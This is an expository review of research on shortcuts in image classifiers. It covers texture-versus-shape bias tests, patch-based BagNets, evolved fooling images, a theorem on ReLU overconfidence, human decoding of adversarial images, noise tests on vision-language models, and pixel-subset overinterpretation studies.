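A pasted object can also change what a model finds in the rest of the picture. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it in small steps. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it labelled the elephant a chair. Its results for other objects also changed, including some that the elephant did not touch. It no longer detected a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

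To measure how common this was, they moved pasted objects across 29 photographs. For each position, they paired the detector's boxes with boxes of the same class in the unedited picture and calculated their overlap. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap, allowing for missing or extra boxes, fell below 0.5. On average, 20.6% of positions were affected. The figure fell to 4.5% when they kept only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original detections. Most of the effect therefore came from objects hiding each other, but a pasted object sometimes changed detections it did not cover.

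An elephant in a living room is also an odd combination, and a detector might make errors because it has never seen the two together. Rosenfeld and colleagues controlled for this by copying an object from a photograph and pasting it elsewhere in the same photograph. The detector still made errors, and in one picture it labelled a cow's foot near a television a "remote". This control removes the unfamiliar combination of objects but leaves the pasted edges, which the researchers name as a possible cause. Moving a plain grey patch of the same shape across the room would show how much a cut-out affects the detector regardless of what it depicts.

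A detector can also make errors at a distance without having learned which objects belong together. Detectors propose many overlapping boxes and discard those that overlap a box with a higher confidence score. If the elephant partly covers a chair and the chair's box disappears, a couch box that was discarded for overlapping it may return, which can cause further changes across the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this mechanism themselves.

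They also closely examined one error, in which a detector had labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the bounding box did not correct the label. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog". The noise depicted no scene, so its influence can't reflect a learned link between dogs and their surroundings. A detector's label can therefore depend on the pixels around an object even without a shortcut.

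### A cat in elephant skin

Texture is another cue that a model might use instead of the object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. ("CNNs" are convolutional neural networks.) They used style transfer, which adjusts an image until its features in a trained network match those of two photographs in different ways. It matches the layout of the features in one photograph, and the statistics of which features occur together, regardless of position, in the other. Combining a cat with a close-up of elephant skin gives a picture of a cat covered in grey wrinkles. A ResNet-50 labelled one such picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

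The full test had 1,280 pictures, made from 160 photographs of objects on white and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories. For things like bottles, the "texture" was a photograph of many bottles side by side. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated:

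shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture. AlexNet chose the shape 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tried simpler pictures, such as black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but that result is hard to interpret because the networks had not been trained on anything like them. The conflict pictures keep more of the statistics of ordinary photographs, and the researchers combined only objects and textures that all four networks had recognised separately. They also made conflict pictures without style transfer, by filling silhouettes with texture. People still favoured the shape, but the networks' bias towards texture was weaker, so part of the original result probably came from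 how the pictures were made.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had made every photograph look like a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer helped to identify the object, and the network's shape share rose from 22% to 81%, so its design didn't force it to use texture. The training and test pictures were made with different style-transfer methods, so the network had not simply adapted to the marks of one method. But it had still been trained on over a million stylised pictures before being tested on more of them.

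### Classifying from small patches

An experiment can avoid edited pictures altogether by restricting the classifier. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which examine each small patch of a photograph on its own and then average the results. In simplified notation, the score for label c is:

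z_c = (1/N) Σₚ w_c · h(p)

Here h(p) is a list of 2,048 features computed only from patch p, w_c holds the weights for label c, and N is the number of patches. Because the scores are averaged, a patch's position in the picture doesn't affect the result. A BagNet can detect an eye and a paw but can't check that they are in the right places.

A BagNet using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, in images of 224 by 224, ranked the correct label among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 17 by 17, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%. On unedited photographs, a model can therefore get most of the way to a normal score from small details, without using the object's overall structure.

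This shows that the shortcut is available, but ordinary networks may not take it. Brendel and Bethge also tested an ordinary network, VGG-16, on photographs scrambled in a way that kept their local statistics. Its top-five accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. Distant parts of the image affected each other more in newer and deeper networks, so a BagNet is a poorer model of those.

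The useful patches often showed small shapes rather than texture in the everyday sense. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. The fingers are a shortcut much like the grass behind sheep, except that they are in the foreground.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

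In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue that the conflict test mismeasures what networks rely on. The test's texture images contain colour and pieces of outline as well as texture. The texture also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the object does. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

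*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the second objection with an experiment. Removing the background texture from the conflict pictures, with no change to the networks, raised the shape scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on stylised pictures had.

Burgert and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, that a network may choose texture in a conflict because the texture is more prominent, even if it depends more on shape in ordinary photographs. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into 9 squares and shuffled them to disrupt overall shape, and used 36 squares to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. They used 800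 images from the same 16 categories and tested 20 people, who chose from written names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited images.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
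| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when the squares were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence. CLIP's results were the closest to people's on every change.

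The comparison between columns is not entirely fair. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffling. In further tests that reduced two cues at once, networks did better when only shape remained than when only texture did. This supports the conclusion but depends on the same filters.

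Shuffling also has the cutting-and-pasting problem, because it fills the picture with straight seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some modern training methods already expose networks to similar blocky images, so the improvement from 27.6% to 61.8% may partly reflect practice with seams. Drawing the seams while leaving every square in place would be a suitable control, comparable to the same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues.

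Both sides find that an older ResNet-50 relies heavily on small patterns, and the shuffling results are consistent with the patch experiments. Cutting a 224-pixel image into 36 squares makes each about 37 pixels wide, so almost every 33-pixel patch that a BagNet might use would cross a seam. The dispute is partly about whether to call such patterns texture or local shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, though each bottle has a shape.

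### How much the score depends on the test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both approaches. They object that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for fine texture and still rely on ratios, but most of their criticism concerns the conflict pictures. In their study of 88 people, agreement on these pictures was 0.73 for naming the shape and 0.29 for naming the texture, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People's preference for shape may therefore be partly due to difficulty making out the textures.

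The networks also did poorly on the conflict pictures. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the top answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so about three quarters matched neither. With a restricted list of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either shape or texture was 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted list, even though the pictures were the same.

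Kim and colleagues' own test shows shape and texture separately. It uses ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, a network scores 1 if the correct label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the network does not lean strongly towards texture. However, Kim and colleagues chose categories and pictures to make the two cues about equally recognisable, which may itself pull the score towards the middle. Their pictures are also unnatural, though the networks did better on them than on the conflict pictures, identifying 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

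### Shape in larger models

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), small networks trained in the standard way with TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, still favoured texture on conflict tests. Adding guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. Training on images and captions may have a similar effect on a larger scale. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, a large model that learns from images without labels. The conflict pictures had not shown a clear preference across the OpenCLIP models.

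In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a wide range of vision-language models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, on the original conflict pictures. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape shares ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they wrote short captions, most fell between 54.1% and 73.2%, with outliers as low as 38.2%. These shares are far above the 22% of a ResNet-50 and well below the 96% of people. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may score differently. Scores are also hard to compare across papers, because *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the scores for each category, while Gavrikov and colleagues pool all the pictures.

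The language model doesn't seem to be the main source of the preference for shape. CLIP's image encoder, which many of these systems use, had a shape share of about 60% on its own. When Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven vision-language models with their encoders, the share was higher in five of the models and lower in six. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction.

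Gavrikov and colleagues could change the shape share by rewording the question. They asked a model to identify the shape or the texture, or had another language model search for effective prompts, and moved the share as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little change in accuracy. The prompts could not have done this if the encoder had passed on only one of the two cues.

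## Objects seen in noise

Edited photographs still contain pieces of real things, such as a duck or a patch of elephant skin, but fooling images need not contain any. The best-known example looks like television static, and AlexNet labelled it "lion". Nguyen and colleagues call it "white noise static", but only their starting pictures were random. In a long search, a program kept changing pixels and saved the changes that raised AlexNet's confidence. The result therefore does not show that AlexNet would label ordinary static "lion".

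### Breeding a picture

The program was an evolutionary algorithm, which improves pictures by mutation and selection. It kept an archive with one slot for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and each slot held the picture to which AlexNet had given the highest confidence for that label so far. The program repeatedly picked a picture from the archive at random, changed it slightly and ran the result through AlexNet. If the new picture scored higher for any label than the picture in that label's slot, it replaced that picture. The program selected pictures only by AlexNet's confidence, so a picture could hold the lion slot without looking like a lion to a person.

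Nguyen and colleagues stored the pictures in two ways. In one, direct encoding, every pixel had its own three numbers, which started at random values. Each number at first had a 10% chance of mutating, and this chance halved every 1,000 generations. Neighbouring pixels changed independently, so the results still looked like static.

With indirect encoding, the program stored a small pattern-generating network instead of the pixels. This network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, using functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position makes the pattern repeat from top to bottom. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture in an orderly way. On a website called Picbreeder, people had already used such networks to breed pictures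 that others could recognise. The researchers hoped their search would produce recognisable pictures too, but it mostly did not.

They also tested LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. The table shows the median confidence at the end of each search.

| Network | Type of picture | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
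| LeNet (digits) | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

LeNet was very easy to fool with static. Within 50 generations, every run of the search produced images of static that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was much harder to fool this way. The search reached 99% confidence for only 45 labels, fewer than one in twenty, so the well-known static images are examples of AlexNet's worst failures.

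The regular patterns received much higher confidence scores. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real ImageNet photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly, so a typical evolved pattern scored about as well as a correctly labelled photograph. The comparison favours the patterns because each was the best picture a search had found for its label, while nobody had selected the photographs for high confidence.

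The low figure for static is also partly due to a weak search. Nguyen and colleagues tried a third method, gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the confidence in a chosen label instead of relying on random mutations. It produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network labelled with 99.99% confidence. When the researchers added steps that discouraged extreme pixel values or blurred the picture slightly, more recognisable features appeared, usually with somewhat lower confidence. The appearance of a fooling image therefore depends on the search method as well as on what the network has learned.

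### Stitching without a ball

Many of the regular patterns contain parts of the object named in their label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Patterns that LeNet labelled "1" tend to have vertical bars, and those it labelled "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The search could succeed by producing only features that separate one label from the others, without adding the rest of the object. The "starfish" combines the orange of the animal with the blue of water, and the blue may be a shortcut like the grass behind sheep.

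Many patterns also repeat the same part many times. This might only be because the networks that generated them tend to repeat things, so Nguyen and colleagues deleted some of the copies by hand. AlexNet's confidence fell slightly in many pictures. If the network had learned how a whole object fits together, the extra copies should have lowered its confidence, since real objects rarely have dozens of identical parts. The researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of overall structure. The success of BagNets, which add up evidence from separate patches, is consistent with this conclusion.

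A single pattern shows only part of what a network uses. Different runs found different patterns for the same label, while related labels within one run, such as three kinds of lizard, often had similar patterns. The search did poorly on cats and dogs. ImageNet has so many breeds that a pattern that raises the score for one spaniel probably raises it for another, and the softmax then splits the confidence between them. AlexNet may also have learned cats and dogs better, because it had seen more pictures of them.

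Fooling images made for one network sometimes fool another. Nguyen and colleagues found that two networks with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the ImageNet patterns, though both were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same top label to 17.3% of the pictures evolved on AlexNet and 20.7% of those evolved on GoogLeNet. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would match about 0.1% of the time. The networks must therefore have learned some of the same features from ImageNet, but the very high confidence usually depended on details of one network.

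Combining networks did not solve the problem either. The researchers averaged the confidence of three networks with different designs and ran the search against the average. After 4,000 generations, the search had found pictures that received an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels.

### Adding a label for fooling images

Retraining digit-recognition networks with an extra label for fooling images did not stop new images from fooling them. Nguyen and colleagues first trained a network with 6,000 evolved patterns under that label. They then ran a new search against the retrained network, added 1,000 of the new patterns to the training data, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. The median confidence for new fooling images fell to 72.5% with the fourth network but was back at 99.15% with the last.

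Retraining worked much better on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 evolved patterns, about seven times the number of pictures in a normal label. The next search reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The researchers suspect that a network can more easily tell such patterns from photographs than from handwritten digits.

The retrained network seems to have learned the style of the patterns rather than what was missing from them. Given 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 in the class for fooling images. Its error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 42.6%, the same as before retraining. A search that produced pictures in a different style might therefore still fool it.

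### Why confidence can grow without evidence

A classifier like AlexNet learns boundaries that divide all possible pictures, including static, into labelled regions. The region labelled "lion" can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of lions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fooling images lie deep inside such regions, far from any boundary or real photograph. A model that also estimated how likely a picture was to occur could be less confident about unlikely ones, but no such model could handle ImageNet when they wrote.

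*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network acts as a linear formula, in which each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

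Now take almost any picture x and multiply all its pixel values by a number α that keeps growing. The picture moves along a straight line. Because the regions have flat sides and no dents, a straight line that leaves one of them can never come back to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the score for each label i changes at a constant rate:

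zᵢ(αx) = α·sᵢ + bᵢ

Here sᵢ is the slope for label i and bᵢ is a constant. The label with the largest slope eventually has the highest score, and its lead over the others keeps growing. Since softmax depends only on differences between scores, the confidence in that label approaches 100%.

Suppose there are two labels, with a lion score of 0.3α + 2 and a dog score of 0.2α + 5. At α = 1 the dog score is higher, and the confidence in "lion" is about 5%. The scores are equal at α = 30. At α = 100 the lion score is 7 points higher, which gives a confidence in "lion" of 99.9%, even though raising α only made the numbers in the picture larger and added no lion-like features.

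The theorem requires that no two labels have identical slopes in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. A more serious limit, which they also point out, is that real pixel values have a maximum. Multiplying the values soon exceeds it and the result is no longer an image, so the theorem does not directly apply to fooling images. They therefore tested the effect on four small image datasets. When they scaled up random noise, then forced the values back into the permitted range, ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

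They also measured confidence on noise before and after a search, which helps correct the story about random static. The noise was smoothed, so it looked more like soft blotches than television static. The search could change each pixel value by up to 30% of its full range. The table shows the average confidence of ordinary networks.

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Noise | Noise after a search |
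|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 labels) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 labels) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Noise can therefore produce fairly high confidence without any search, at least in small networks with few labels, but reaching near-certainty on every dataset took a search.

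Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give all labels equal confidence on noise. For CIFAR-10, this lowered the confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten labels, but a new search for noise that the network labelled confidently still raised it to 98.5%. When they also searched for such noise during training and trained the network on the worst they found, a new search raised the confidence to only 11.2%. The error rate on ordinary photographs did not rise. However, the training did not make the network less confident about unfamiliar kinds of object. Its confidence on photographs of them from CIFAR-100 was 76.4%, the same as without this training.

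The theorem also makes a fooling image weaker evidence of a shortcut. Even a ReLU network that recognised lions in every photograph by the animal alone would assign almost 100% confidence to some label far from its training data. The red stitching is better evidence of what AlexNet learned than the 99% confidence. The theorem doesn't cover the transformers in most current vision-language models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

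### Can people read the patterns?

Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as unrecognisable to people, but noted that some make sense to someone who knows the label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with about 200 people in each experiment, using 48 of the regular patterns and eight of the static images. In most of the tasks, they told participants that a machine had given each picture a surprising label and asked them to guess the label.

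People saw all eight static pictures at once, with a label and five photographs of the object it named, and picked the picture that fitted best. The table combines these results with the average agreement that Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Task | People counted as above chance | Average agreement with the network | Expected by chance |
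|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern: network's label among 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Static: one picture out of eight | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The first two columns of figures give very different impressions. With 48 labels, guessing would produce one match in 48 pictures on average, so two matches were enough to count a person as agreeing with the network. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. Zhou and Firestone got nearly the same result in another version with 48 labels, which asked "What is this?" Across both versions, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half or more of the pictures.

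The agreement was real, but some of the patterns accounted for most of it. A few looked like the object named in their label, such as a chainlink fence. Others had a colour or a curve that fitted the label but also fitted several other labels. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then chose wrong answers that also suited the pattern. For a fluorescent orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With random wrong answers, they agreed 49.8% of the time. The network could also have chosen any of these alternative labels, but it was more than 99% confident in its own.

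The results depended as much on the choice of picture as on the choice of labels. Dujmović and colleagues took two fooling images for each of ten labels, the one people had judged most like the object and the one they had judged least like it. The network was equally confident in both. People did much better than chance on the images judged most like the object and worse than chance on the others. If the network and people recognized penguins in the same way, people's results on the two penguin pictures should not have differed so much.

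To test whether people see the same things as networks in patterns that fool many networks, the researchers selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks chosen at random agreed on more than 90% of these pictures, but when people had to choose between closely matched labels, a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The test was particularly hard because the researchers chose the competing labels using other people's descriptions of the pictures, so a score below chance is not surprising. It still shows that people see something in the patterns, and that what they see often differs from the networks' labels.

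The results for static conflict more directly. People in Zhou and Firestone's experiment did better than chance on all eight evolved static images, which often have a small object-like blob near the centre, visible on very close inspection. Dujmović and colleagues made new static with a gradient method and asked people to pick the right picture out of three. People performed at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single picture, although the networks were more than 99% confident in each. Evolved static may therefore contain shapes that people can find, while the patterns in gradient-made static can consist entirely of non-robust features.

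Zhou and Firestone suggest that people and networks differ partly because their tasks differ. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier cannot express the difference between looking like something and being it, because it can only choose the label that fits best. This explains why a network might label a page of red stitching "baseball", but not why its confidence is so high or why it confidently labels static in which people find nothing.

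According to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), people who expect to see faces or letters also report them in about a third of pictures that contain only random noise. Researchers can average the pictures that triggered these reports to recover a rough image of what the people were looking for. They have used a similar method on classifiers, showing them random noise instead of searching for images that fool them.

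### Noise and vision-language models

A vision-language model is not limited to a fixed list of objects, so it can answer that a picture shows static or that it can't answer the question. No one seems to have published a count of how often current general-purpose models name an object when shown pure static and simply asked what it is. Existing tests mostly use noise to check whether a model needs the picture to answer a particular question.

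The most detailed results come from medicine. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a certain finding, such as a sign of disease. They then replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise. Three models, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, never answered "yes" to the noise. Gemma declined to answer 840 of the questions (45%) when shown the noise and 1,599 when shown a photograph of a cat.

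Answering "no" avoids reporting something that is not there, but in a hospital it would give a false all-clear, so declining to answer is better. Two other models were less sensitive to the image. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever it was shown, and Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of its correct answers when noise replaced the X-rays.

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a plain classifier without a language model, and it answered "yes" to 76.6% of the questions about the noise. It could have answered "no" for every finding, whereas AlexNet had to choose one object from a list. But all the questions were about the same noise picture, so the classifier gave the same answer each time a finding came up, and another picture might have produced a very different percentage.

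Earlier models depended heavily on the wording of the question. In *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024), models given random noise correctly answered "no" to about 70% of questions about where an object was, but to only about 15% of questions about visual context, which mention the object less directly. The images contained no objects in either case, so the difference must come from how the models handled the text.

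Other recent work uses noise in a similar way but does not measure how often models invent objects. *To See or To Please* (2026) uses noise as an alternative to a black picture when checking how much an answer depends on the image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tells models to decide first whether a picture is relevant, unrelated, or blank or noisy, and to answer only if it is relevant. A model that declines under these instructions might still name an object without them. Models can also answer confidently when there is no picture, which *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

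Gradually adding noise to a photograph shows what happens between these extremes. In an example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear. As the noise increased, it first answered wrongly that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, and only later said that the picture was too noisy to make out details. This example covers only one photograph.

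Tests with ambiguous pictures are also rare, and they tend to address other questions. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, but it studies their associations and their predictions of what different groups of people would see. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) uses objects that happen to look like faces. Several models answered "human" where people saw an animal or a cartoon, so they responded to a real resemblance but mislabeled it.

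The images that fooled AlexNet were found by searching for pictures it would misclassify. None of the noise tests on vision-language models described here included such a search, so a model that reports no object in ordinary noise has passed a much easier test.

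## Pixel patterns that people cannot read

A fooling image comes from a search that invents its pixels. A search can also start with a real photograph and remove pixels for as long as a network stays confident in its answer. Often only a few dozen scattered dots are left, which mean nothing to a person even though each keeps its original colour.

The method comes from *What made you do this?* by Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018). Let f(x) be the network's confidence in its answer for a photograph x. Let x_S be a copy that keeps only a set S of pixels and fills in the rest with the average value over all images. The set is sufficient, for a chosen threshold τ, if

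f(x_S) ≥ τ

A sufficient input subset is a set of pixels, S, that is enough on its own for the network's confidence to reach a chosen threshold, and no smaller part of S is enough. With a threshold of 0.99, the network must be at least 99% confident when given only the pixels in S.

Nobody can check every possible set of pixels, so the researchers use a search called backward selection. The program tries masking each remaining pixel, runs the network each time, and then masks the one whose loss lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. It then restores the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, and stops as soon as the confidence reaches the threshold.

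Suppose a picture has four pixels, A, B, C and D, and the threshold is 0.9. The program masks A first because that leaves the highest confidence, 0.97. It masks B next, again because that leaves the highest confidence, which is now 0.88. Masking C then raises the confidence to 0.93, because C was lowering it. After masking D as well, the program works backwards. It restores D, finds that D alone gives a confidence above the threshold, and returns D as the subset. If it had stopped when the confidence first fell below 0.9, it would have returned B, C and D.

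The result is minimal only in the sense that masking any one of its pixels breaks the condition. A quite different set of pixels might be smaller.

### Fifty-one pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran this search on photographs from CIFAR-10. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels, so one search takes about 525,000 runs of the network. The three networks they tested needed an average of only 22 to 26 pixels to be 99% confident.

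For their main experiment, they kept only the 5% of pixels (about 51) in each photograph that the search masked last. They tested the original networks on these pictures and trained new networks on them alone. For comparison, they repeated both steps with 5% of pixels chosen at random.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
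| Full photographs | Selected 5% | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Full photographs | Random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

Four people also tried to classify 100 of the reduced photographs. They classified 19.2% correctly with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with half. Guessing would give 10%, and people classify about 94% of the full photographs correctly.

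Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier assigns a label with high confidence based on parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful. To check whether the networks were simply overconfident, they adjusted each network's confidence to match how often it was right. ResNet20's average subset of pixels grew only from 2.4% to 2.9% of the picture. VGG16's grew to 8.3%, but only 23 photographs reached 99% confidence after the adjustment.

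The comparison with people is uneven because the search picked pixels that kept one network confident, and nobody searched for the 51 pixels that would help a person most. That network's 92.48% therefore mainly shows that the search worked. The third row of the table is more surprising because those networks were trained from scratch. The researchers take this result as proof that the selected pixels are real signals in the data, which hold for new photographs as well as the training ones.

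### A tenth of an ImageNet photograph

The full search would need about 4 billion runs of the network for a single ImageNet photograph. Carter and colleagues therefore used a faster version, which estimates the effect of masking each pixel from one gradient calculation and masks 100 pixels at a time. They kept 10% of the pixels in each photograph. The table shows how often the correct label ranked first and, in brackets, how often it ranked in the top five.

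| Trained on | Tested on | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full photographs | Full photographs | 77.2% (93.5%) | 76.1% (92.9%) |
| Full photographs | Selected 10% | 73.9% (83.4%) | 45.1% (64.1%) |
| Selected 10% | Selected 10% | 71.4% (83.7%) | 65.7% (80.5%) |
| Full photographs | Random 10% | 0.8% (2.6%) | 0.3% (1.0%) |
| Random 10% | Random 10% | 64.5% (85.4%) | 55.7% (79.1%) |

The 71.4% looks less remarkable given the 64.5% for random pixels. A tenth of a 299-by-299 photograph is about 8,940 pixels, roughly as many as in a whole 95-by-95 picture. Scattered evenly, they may show enough of the object for a network trained on such pictures to recognise it. Inception v3's top-five accuracy was even slightly higher with random pixels than with selected ones, possibly because the search keeps evidence for a single label and discards evidence for the alternatives.

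The selected pixels often lay outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. In a photograph of a giant panda, they included bamboo, and in pictures of traffic lights and street signs, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the sufficient subsets clustered along the image borders. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

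The search method may cause some of this clustering. On CIFAR-10, where the researchers could run both the fast and full searches, the fast search favoured the edges and the full search produced a different map. For ResNet20, the full search favoured the bottom border, but only because many pixels tied and the program broke ties in a fixed order. When it broke them at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. The ImageNet subsets come only from the fast search, which often removed the most influential pixels first.

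Carter and colleagues answer that every subset is sufficient, whichever search found it. That is true, but a network doesn't necessarily depend on pixels that are sufficient. A photograph of a panda could have one sufficient subset in the bamboo and another in the panda's face, and a search that returned only the bamboo would make the network look worse than it is.

### When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

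A more serious objection to the claim that the pixels are real signals is that a trained network helped choose them after seeing the whole photograph, so the choice of pixels may reveal the network's answer.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied L2X, an earlier method that trains two networks together. The first receives a whole handwritten digit and selects pixels, and the second names the digit from only those pixels. With one pixel per picture, the pair was 96.0% accurate. A single pixel can't show which digit it belongs to. The first network had recognised the digit and passed on its answer through its choice of pixel, for example by selecting one position for every 3 and another for every 7.

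Jethani and colleagues exposed the code by testing the same selections with a network that had trained on randomly chosen pixels and so could not have learned it. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. They warn that retraining a network on selected pixels doesn't rule out this problem, because the new network can learn the code. Carter and colleagues' main evidence comes from this kind of retraining. Their search did not train the selecting network to produce a code, but the pixels the search chose still depend on that network's output.

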